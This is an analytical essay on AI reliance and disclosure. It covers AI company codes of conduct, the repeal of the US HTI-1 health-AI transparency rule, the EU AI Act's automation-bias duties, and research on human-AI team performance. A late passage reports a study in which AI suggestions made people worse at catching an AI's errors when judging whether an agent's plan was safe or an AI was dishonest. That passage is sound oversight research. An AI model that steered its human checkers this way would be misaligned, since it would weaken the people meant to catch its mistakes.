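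A model can contribute to this by being honest about its uncertainty. Thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "calibrated" among the constitution's honesty properties. But that is a description of intended behaviour, and users would still need evidence that Claude's expressed confidence matches its accuracy.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, models should express uncertainty when it ought to affect what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm. The first version, from May 2024, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On this ranking, a model should sometimes decline to answer rather than guess with a caveat. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance that models should support users' ties to other people and not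 encourage emotional reliance on the assistant.

In September 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft for the MAI models it develops itself. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) mostly describes clauses about human control. For example, models must not hide information from human auditors, and they must stop at an agreed point when working independently. These rules relate to reliance indirectly, because auditors with complete records can judge a system's work in ways that an ordinary user cannot.

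The Code applies to specific models rather than whole products. Microsoft also hosts models that the Code does not cover, so a user would have to know which model produced an answer to know whether the Code applied to it.

### What the companies promise

None of these documents promises users anything about the next answer they will get. Anthropic uses its constitution in training but acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its released models do not fully reflect the Model Spec. Microsoft's Code is further from being a promise. According to Hennis, the company does not yet use it in training and describes it as a "north star" rather than a guarantee of present performance. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the Code is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.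 The draft leaves contractual terms unchanged, so even a final version would not remove a disclaimer like Copilot's.

If Claude confidently gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine, it has failed to meet the constitution's standard of calibration, and Anthropic has a reason to improve its training. But the constitution gives the user no remedy and no figure for how often such mistakes happen. An essay in Lawfare criticizes it partly for this reason, arguing that it leaves the implications for users "thinly specified" while its human-like picture of Claude may encourage people to trust it. The concern is reasonable because a description of good character invites the kind of trust that can be betrayed, even if the company promises only to aim for that character.

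The documents are still useful because they give outsiders something to test. Hennis advises organizations that buy AI to treat Microsoft's Code as evidence rather than a control. But until someone tests the models, the Code is evidence only of what Microsoft intends.

A company could turn one of these aims into a contract clause by adding a task and a number. "The model should be calibrated" might become "At least 95% of the model's 'almost certain' answers about dates in documents are correct". An outside tester could then collect several hundred such answers and count the mistakes.

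### Too many uses to test

A company could reasonably object that nobody can write such contracts for everything a general-purpose assistant does. Suppose people use one for 200 kinds of task in 20 languages. Testing each combination on 500 cases would require two million tests, and the company would have to repeat them whenever it replaced the model. Users might also assume that a good result on meeting minutes applies to a lease. A broad warning that any answer may be wrong is true, covers uses that nobody foresaw, and doesn't go out of date with each update.

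These are good reasons to keep a general warning, but they don't justify offering only that. If ten kinds of task accounted for 60% of requests in English, the company could test those on 5,000 cases and describe everything else as untested. The two-million figure is an argument against testing everything, which the company doesn't need to do before publishing the first contract.

Companies should start with the tasks they advertise. A company that promotes its assistant for summarising documents has already chosen that task from thousands. It can publish any evidence it has that the assistant summarises well, but if it has none, it should not encourage people to rely on the assistant for that task.

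Broad warnings also serve the company better than its users. They may reduce its liability, but they have weak and mixed effects on what people do, as noted earlier.

Unadvertised tasks matter too, because people will ask about medicines and legal deadlines whether or not a company mentions them. A company might also choose to test only the tasks its assistant does well. If it lacks good evidence for a serious use, the company could at least give a specific warning, such as "We have not tested this assistant on medicine doses. Ask a pharmacist."

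Competition is a harder problem, because a company that admits that one in seven of its summaries contains a false statement may lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's summaries are worse. Companies therefore have little reason to disclose first, which is an argument for requiring every competitor to disclose the same facts, as a US rule once did for some health software.

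## A US rule that made health AI state its purpose, and its repeal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, helped establish the idea that an AI model should come with a model card, a short document that states the model's purpose and its test results, with separate results for different groups of people. Model cards were voluntary, so a company with poor results could choose not to publish one. In January 2025 a US rule, HTI-1, made a similar disclosure compulsory for many of the AI tools in hospitals' record systems. The government finalized its repeal less than two years later.

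### What developers had to disclose

HTI-1 set conditions that electronic health record software had to meet to be certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to join some Medicare programs. According to the National Law Review, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, so a condition of certification affects almost every hospital.

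ONC first set requirements of this kind in 2012, as it recounts in the Federal Register (2025). Record systems that offered medical advice had to show where the advice came from, for example by citing a publication. Showing the source works for a fixed rule such as "warn if the patient takes both of these drugs", because a doctor can look up the research behind it, but not for a tool based on patterns found in the data of thousands of past patients.

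HTI-1 therefore added requirements for predictive tools. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of these tools, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions. Examples include a sepsis alert and a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital soon.

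Certified software that offered such a tool had to let users see 31 facts about it, which ONC called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, summarizes them. They included who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer had validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. The aim was to let users judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

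Hospitals could add to these records. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the software had to let a limited group of users revise the source attributes and give feedback on the tool, including what action they had taken. A hospital that tested a tool on its own patients could therefore add its results to the developer's. Developers also had to publish an account of how they managed the tool's risks and review it every year.

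The rule had a large gap. After complaints that the draft was too broad, ONC limited it to tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified product, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The rule did not require a record for a sepsis alert that a hospital built itself or added from outside the certified product.

### A record for a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs urgent treatment. Here is part of an invented record for an imaginary sepsis alert that monitors patients' vital signs and test results.

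| Source attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and funding | The company that makes the hospital's record software, using its own money |
| Intended use | To prompt a nurse or doctor to reassess a patient within an hour, not to diagnose sepsis or start treatment |
| Intended patients | Adults on general wards |
| Known risks and limits | Untested in pregnancy; misses more cases when patients take drugs that suppress fever |
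| Training data | 120,000 stays at four city hospitals, 2016–2020 |
| Validation | 10,000 stays at two other hospitals |
| Performance | Sounded in 1,500 stays, in 360 of which the patient had sepsis; stayed silent in 240 stays with sepsis |
| Maintenance | The developer checks accuracy every six months, most recently in March 2026 |

The performance figures could change what a nurse does. In the test, 6% of patients had sepsis. Among patients with an alert, 24% had it (360 of 1,500), compared with about 3% of the rest (240 of 8,500). A nurse who knew this would examine a patient promptly after an alert, but she wouldn't assume the patient had sepsis, because about three in four alerts were false. If a patient looked ill, the lack of an alert wouldn't reassure her, because the tool missed 240 of the 600 cases, or 40%.

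The entries on intended patients and known limits matter for particular people. If the alert sounds for a pregnant woman, nobody knows whether the 24% applies to her. If a patient is taking a drug that suppresses fever, the absence of an alert gives the nurse even less information than usual.

The funding source and training data dates would hardly affect what the nurse does in the next ten minutes. A designer could put the useful facts beside the alert: "About 1 alert in 4 is sepsis. Misses 4 cases in 10. Not tested in pregnancy." She could read them without opening anything, and the other entries could stay on a separate page for people with more time.

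### The repeal

ONC proposed dropping the requirement in December 2025, as part of a broader rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven (Healthcare Dive, 2025). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. But ONC kept its full plan for predictive tools, so the source attributes, the duty to keep them up to date and the risk management requirements all end on 28 December 2026.

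The $1.55 billion is the health department's estimate of what the rule will save. It is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% a year ($108.1 million ÷ 0.07 is about $1,544 million). The estimate covers all of HTI-5, so it doesn't show how much the source attributes cost.

In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lighter requirements will give developers more time for what hospitals and doctors need, and will bring in competitors by making certification easier. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC justified removing the model cards by saying that clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also held that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule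 against discrimination in health care.

A large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed their removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some said the cards' main readers had always been the hospital teams responsible for buying software, overseeing AI and keeping patients safe, not clinicians at the bedside. ONC acknowledged that transparency was valuable but still removed the requirement.

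Not all the companies that had to write the model cards wanted them removed. In KFF Health News' *Trump and Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards for AI Healthcare Tools*, Leigh Burchell of the health record developer Altera Digital Health says the industry's trade group had "a lot of different perspectives" on the question, which was unusual for it. The group still thought companies should be open about the data behind their AI. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026), which Burchell chairs, welcomed several of its changes but did not mention model cards.

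### Did anyone open the records?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued against the repeal in a February 2026 letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). The letter quotes ONC's claim that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute.

ONC's claim is weaker than it sounds. Record software may log who opens which screen, but hospitals and developers have little reason to publish the logs, so there would probably be no public evidence whether or not people used the records. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year when ONC made the claim.

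Still, probably few clinicians looked. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened the links beside a chatbot's answers, even though they had no sick patients waiting. In its letter, California gives no count of its own, but it reports that health care providers told the state's investigators how important it was to get clear information from software companies.

ONC also said it had no public evidence that the requirement had improved care, for instance by leading hospitals to remove untested algorithms or to test tools on local data. California responded mostly with evidence that people wanted transparency. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, collected more than 150 responses from its members in March 2025, and about 90% rated transparency in AI as important. But respondents gave up nothing by choosing that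 rating, and people who join such a coalition are more likely than most to consider transparency important.

The state's own inquiry, which began in August 2022, is more informative. The state asked hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities when using commercial decision tools. Many said they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the tool was built, because the seller treated the details as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data, but they did not report checking whether this made the results fairer.

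These answers describe reliance with very little warrant, since a hospital would get the same assurance from the maker of a biased tool. They are a good reason to want a rule like HTI-1 but poor evidence that it worked, because the inquiry started more than two years before developers had to supply the records. The letter gives no example of a hospital that rejected a tool, or used it differently, after reading its source attributes.

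Neither ONC, which repealed the requirement, nor California, which defended it, had good evidence about whether it worked. ONC could have helped to settle the question by surveying the people who choose hospitals' software about which tools they had turned down or restricted since January 2025, and why.

### When a few readers are enough

Those people were among the intended readers from the beginning. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* says that the source attributes would help organizations evaluate predictive tools, and that ONC recommended that organizations evaluate them.

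Suppose a committee at a rural hospital is deciding whether to switch on the invented sepsis alert. Only 2% of its patients develop sepsis, compared with 6% in the developer's test. In the test, the alert caught 60% of cases and sounded falsely for about 12% of patients without sepsis. If these rates hold at the rural hospital, this is what the committee can expect from 10,000 stays:

| | Developer's test | Rural hospital |
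|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 600 | 200 |
| Cases the alert catches | 360 | 120 |
| False alarms | 1,140 | about 1,190 |
| Alerts that are right | 1 in 4 | 1 in 11 |

With ten false alarms for every real case, nurses would soon learn to ignore the alert. The committee might refuse the tool, ask for a setting that triggers fewer alerts, or run it silently for three months to see how it performs. The committee can calculate the ratio of false alarms to real cases only if it has the developer's figures.

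Low use by clinicians is poor evidence that the records have low value, unless the committees didn't read them either. Few people read the inspection report on a lift, but most passengers are safer because somebody did. Similarly, if five committee members each open a record once and no nurse ever does, the record would look useless judged by the number of openings, even though those five readings would have affected 10,000 stays.

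ONC's point about clinicians does count against one part of HTI-1, the requirement that developers build screens showing users the source attributes. If the actual readers sit on committees, a public web page might have served them as well for less money. ONC could have dropped the screens and kept the disclosure. California's letter similarly says that difficulty in using model cards is a reason to revise them rather than abandon them.

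A committee also needs to know what to look for. The letter's main example of a harmful algorithm comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, and it estimated need from the cost of each patient's past health care. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs.

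An expert who read that the tool predicted cost might have spotted the problem. Others might have thought cost a sensible measure, since sicker people generally cost more to treat. Somebody had to compare the algorithm's scores with how ill patients were to find out how far it misjudged Black patients. A disclosure makes it easier to ask for such a test but does not replace it.

Disclosure also depends on the developer telling the truth. The letter mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health AI company accused of making false claims to hospitals about its products. A company that misleads customers in its advertising could do the same in a source attribute. But the hospital can at least check a written figure against its own patients, and hold the company to it if it is wrong.

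### Who has to ask now

Developers had told ONC it was unacceptable that other technology companies could sell similar health AI without meeting the same requirements. The complaint was fair, because a company can lose sales by disclosing information that its rivals don't. California replied that the government shouldn't lower its standards to match the least regulated companies, especially when nearly every hospital uses certified software. The complaint is an argument for applying the requirements to every company, but ONC couldn't do that through a voluntary certificate.

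The other federal rules don't fill the gap either. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For these tools, the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left, and it addresses discrimination rather than accuracy, so a sepsis alert that misses 40% of cases in every group could comply with it.

That rule also places its duty on hospitals and doctors, who must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. From 28 December, a hospital that wants to know a tool's inputs will have to ask the developer.

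This could create more work than it saves. Suppose a developer spends 300 hours a year writing and updating the record for a tool that 400 hospitals use. If each hospital instead spends five hours getting the same facts, the total is 2,000 hours. (These figures are invented, and the total would be much lower if the developer chose to keep publishing the record.) California objected that ONC's proposal overlooked the burden on health care providers.

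Some developers will probably keep publishing this information because hospitals want it. The American Hospital Association told ONC that it was critical to patient safety. The Coalition for Health AI also has its own voluntary model card. According to California, 36 health systems were using it in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. But large, well-staffed organizations like these are already the best able to question a supplier, and a developer with an embarrassing result can still decline to fill in the card.

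Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, and to require them again whenever the developer updates the model. This could work better than HTI-1 in one respect, because a contract can give the hospital a remedy if a figure is false or outdated. But it depends on the hospital's bargaining power. KFF Health News cites a 2022 study in which Epic and Oracle Health together held more than 70% of the hospital market for record systems. A single rural hospital may have to accept their standard contract, while a chain of 40 hospitals may be able to negotiate the clause.

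Hospitals will also have to monitor how the tools perform in use. Nonalgorithmic illustrates this with figures from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Some of these may not have been AI errors, if the AI was meant to pass doubtful requests to a person. No record written before the pilot could have contained these figures. They became public only because Medicare had kept count and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the documents.

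A hospital can keep the same kind of count by noting how often its staff override an alert and what happened to the patient. The rural hospital would learn within months whether 1 alert in 11 was right, but only by using the system on its own patients. For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act instead requires the supplier to tell customers how accurate a system is before they use it.

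## The EU AI Act's duties on instructions and over-reliance

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires suppliers of riskier AI systems in many fields to disclose much of what HTI-1 covered in American health software, and to prepare for users who rely too heavily on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

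The Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. If a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and the applicants are neither.

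Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) summarises the two ways a system can count as high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that an outside body must assess under existing EU law. Or its provider may intend it for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment decisions or credit scoring. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

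*EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a recruitment tool can be high-risk if it materially influences a decision, even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### A start date in 2027 or 2028

The Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in products.

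The regulation gives two main reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. A provider that follows the EU's official "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

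The Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates. The duties could therefore begin before there is an agreed standard for human oversight.

Many products will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a ranking tool on the market in November 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are also exempt until then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. In 2028, two employers using similar tools could therefore have quite different duties, depending on when each tool first went on sale.

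### What the provider must write down

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from predictable misuse, and explain how people should oversee the system. The provider must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

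Suppose the provider of the ranking software tests it on 1,000 past applications that experienced recruiters have already judged. The figures are invented.

| | Trained in the country | Trained abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants | 200 | 50 |
| Suitable and recommended | 180 | 30 |
| Not recommended | 560 | 155 |
| Suitable but not recommended | 20 | 20 |

The software recommends 90% of the suitable applicants who trained in the country but only 60% of those who trained abroad. Among applicants it doesn't recommend, about 1 in 8 of those trained abroad is suitable, compared with 1 in 28 of those trained in the country. The provider therefore advises recruiters to read every application from someone trained abroad before rejecting it.

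### From the instructions to the recruiter's screen

Several things could stop this advice from reaching a recruiter. The provider might decide that separate figures for people trained abroad are not "appropriate", or might never test for the difference.

If the figures do reach the supermarket chain, they may stay with the department that bought the software. Article 26 requires deployers to use a system according to its instructions, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But they can organise the oversight as they like, and the article doesn't explicitly require every recruiter to see the instructions. An adviser writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, often finds that deployers regard their duties as "the vendor's job".

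Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, describe measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. So the advice about applicants trained abroad could remain in a manual while the recruiter's screen shows only names and scores.

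If she has 400 applications and two hours, she has 18 seconds for each. She will probably open the top 30. She can override any score, but this doesn't help an applicant whose file she never opens.

A better screen would put the relevant figure beside the score: "Not recommended. In our test, 1 in 8 applicants who trained abroad and received this label was suitable. Read the application before you decide." Her employer would also have to give her time to read the application.

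### The applicant

When a recruiter relies on a wrong score and rejects an applicant, she loses the job even though she did not choose the software, did not rely on it and may know nothing about its accuracy. The recruiter loses little and may never discover the mistake, because employers see how the people they hire perform but seldom learn that someone they rejected would have done well. Recruiters therefore lack the feedback that the students in Jones and colleagues' study needed before their reliance reflected an assistant's accuracy.

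Article 26 requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using the system on them, but doesn't entitle them to the accuracy figures. Article 86 does give people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them.

European data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions, may also help. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice considered whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if a trained person formally made it and everyone complied with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

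### Can awareness reduce over-reliance?

Read literally, the clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will do no more than add a notice about it to their instructions. They argue for a stricter reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and a notice does not make oversight effective if it changes nobody's decisions.

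Evidence from hiring and lending suggests awareness alone won't be enough. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the Commission's research centre, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. The professionals followed 55% of the recommendations, whether or not the AI was biased. Being more vigilant might not have helped, because discrimination that would be obvious across a hundred recommendations may not be visible in a single one.

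Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to ignore a poor algorithm's recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. They want the Act to require tests of human oversight.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports some evidence on the other side. In a University of Washington experiment, people chose job candidates using simulated AI advice, some of it racially biased. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias. But this effect may not carry over to automation bias, which psychologists mostly attribute to inattention rather than prejudice.

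The clause also mentions only over-reliance and leaves out under-reliance, such as the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider could comply by making recruiters doubt all of the software's recommendations, which could hurt applicants it had correctly recommended. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human errors to handing decisions over to machines. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer standards that refer to current research on all the relevant biases.

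### Who is responsible, and how could anyone prove it?

The Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, but the deployer controls many of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but it cannot change the 18 seconds per application, because the supermarket chain decides how many applications a recruiter must handle. The chain also decides how much training she gets and whether anyone holds her accountable for mistakes.

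Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, because the competence, training and support that Article 26 requires make sense only in light of Article 14. This reading is plausible but does not bind the courts. The Digital Omnibus has weakened a related duty. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

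It would be hard to prove that a company had broken the rule on automation bias, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision doesn't show what caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the logs for signs of inattention, such as 200 rejections in ten minutes.

Experts would also need to know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If an employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised level. But interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may still consider the choice fair. EU discrimination law doesn't set a fixed percentage that would settle the question either.

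Checking that the right controls exist is easier than checking how people use them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes confirming that a person can take over from the system and that the system records its actions. A system could pass both checks even if a recruiter approved every ranking unread. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that such rubber-stamping is not oversight. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks more relevant questions, such as whether the interface offers alternatives to a single prediction and whether more than one person oversees each case.

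The most direct evidence would come from testing the recruiters. An employer could add 100 fictional applications to their normal work, 50 of them with deliberately wrong scores. If recruiters who have read a notice about automation bias correct 12 of the wrong scores but also change 10 of the right ones, they can barely tell the two apart, however aware of the bias they feel. If, with a new screen, they correct 30 of the wrong scores and still change 10 of the right ones, the employer has evidence that its oversight works better. Laux and Ruschemeier consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require anything so expensive for every high-risk system.

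### Providers that assess themselves

Article 43 requires an assessment of whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The provider does this itself for every Annex III use except biometrics, so nobody outside the company has to examine recruitment software, for example. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as those documents describe. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

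The Act also exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision, and it lets providers judge whether their own systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely even on a tool meant only to support them. Cuatrecasas notes that ranking software is less likely to qualify, because systems that profile people are always high-risk.

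An employer that relies on the software because it passed assessment is therefore relying on the provider's opinion of its own work. Careful and careless providers can both conclude that they comply, so that conclusion alone gives little warrant for reliance. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems, but it must consider whether there are enough qualified assessors.

The accuracy figures in the instructions are more useful than the provider's conclusion. They are specific enough to be proved wrong, and a provider that breaks the rules risks a large fine, so they are better evidence than the general assurances that Californian hospitals accepted from sellers.

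An employer can also check the provider's figures itself. In the provider's test, 40 of the 715 applicants whom the software did not recommend were suitable, or about 6 in 100. The supermarket chain could have a recruiter read 100 applications that the software did not recommend, without seeing the scores. If she finds 20 suitable people, either the software works less well for the chain than it did in the test, or more of the chain's applicants are suitable. Either way, the chain is rejecting people it would want to hire.

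## What interface design has not fixed

Even with honest accuracy figures, a better interface and more time, a recruiter might still choose worse with hiring software than the software would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone.

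### People with AI against the better of the two

The experiments measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and people did with the AI. Because the tasks and scores varied so much, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely results spread. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| People with AI, compared with | Average difference |
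|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | –0.23 |
| The better of the two, on decisions | –0.27 |
| The better of the two, on creating something | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | –0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the stronger of the two scored higher alone than both did together. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although results were significantly better for creative tasks than for decisions.

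The last two rows matter most to designers. In one set of experiments, people used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People were 55% accurate on the reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They were 81% accurate on the birds on their own and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, whether people using an interface do better than the AI alone can depend on how good they already are at the task.

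Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference in the pooled results, so a designer can't expect an improvement just from adding an explanation. This doesn't prove that every explanation is useless, because good and bad designs may have cancelled each other out.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether dividing the task this way works better.

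Requiring a person working with AI to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone is also too strict a test for some purposes. Where the law requires a person to decide, the useful comparison is with people working alone, and by that measure AI clearly helped.

### Newer models, similar results

Most of the AI in those experiments predated chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (–0.35). The shortfall looks larger than in the earlier review, but the margins of error overlap, and only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably lags behind current models. The researchers checked just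 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the agents' mistakes may remain.

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though this may be because people followed a stronger AI more often. Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. These associations don't establish cause, because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

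There is less evidence in medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria. It pooled two of them and found that clinicians with a language model did 4.9 percentage points better than clinicians without one. But the predicted result for a new setting ranged from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

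Average accuracy can also stay flat while people get worse at catching the AI's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They took the most common answer from three people for each item. When people had no help, these answers were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. When people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers with reasons, their accuracy was 61.7%.

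But on the items Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.7% without its suggestions and 20.6% with them. Out of 1,000 items, people working alone would correctly answer about 127 that Sonnet got wrong, and people with its suggestions about 70. The comparison doesn't establish that the suggestions caused the drop.

The screen listed the suggestions in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence, so nothing showed which one Sonnet rated highest. But when that suggestion was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list rarely picked the right one. On a set of questions about detecting dishonest AI, they picked it 11% of the time, less often than they would have by picking at random. The reasons Sonnet gave, or whatever led it to the wrong answer, seem to have misled them.

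### Users often cannot check the answer

To account for why explanations so often fail, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation lets people do better than both the AI and their own unaided performance only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way out and draws the route. The user can trace that route in seconds, while finding one herself may take minutes. If the route works, she can accept the answer, and if it runs through a wall, she can search for herself. She may therefore do better with this AI than without it, even if it is less accurate than she is.

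A small change to the question removes the benefit. If she wants to know which of three exits is nearest, seeing a route to one of them doesn't help her much with the other two. Fok and Weld predict that she would need to see the shortest route to each. Even in the original maze, a faulty route doesn't prove that there is no way out.

Most explanations in experiments show what influenced the AI, which is much less useful for checking the AI's answer. Suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The label is wrong even though the explanation is plausible. Bad explanations also sometimes lead people to reject correct answers.

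Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results by whether the AI's explanation let people check its answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

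Some answers cannot be checked when the AI gives them. The recruiter can verify that an applicant has a diploma, but no interface can show her whether the applicant will be good at the job.

### Fifty correct answers prove little

A user who can check answers may still check too few to discover a rare failure. Suppose an assistant gets 1% of answers wrong at random, and a user checks 50 of them. The chance that she finds no errors is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

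| Error rate | Chance of no errors in 50 answers | Answers to check for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that she recognizes every error in the answers she checks. If the error rate is still 1% but she recognizes only half of the errors, her chance of noticing none in 50 answers rises from about 60% to 78%.

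Her own experience therefore gives her weak grounds for relying on the assistant. If its error rate doubled to 2%, there would still be a 36% chance that she found nothing wrong in 50 answers and so had no reason to rely on it less. This matters for medicine doses, though hardly for recipes.

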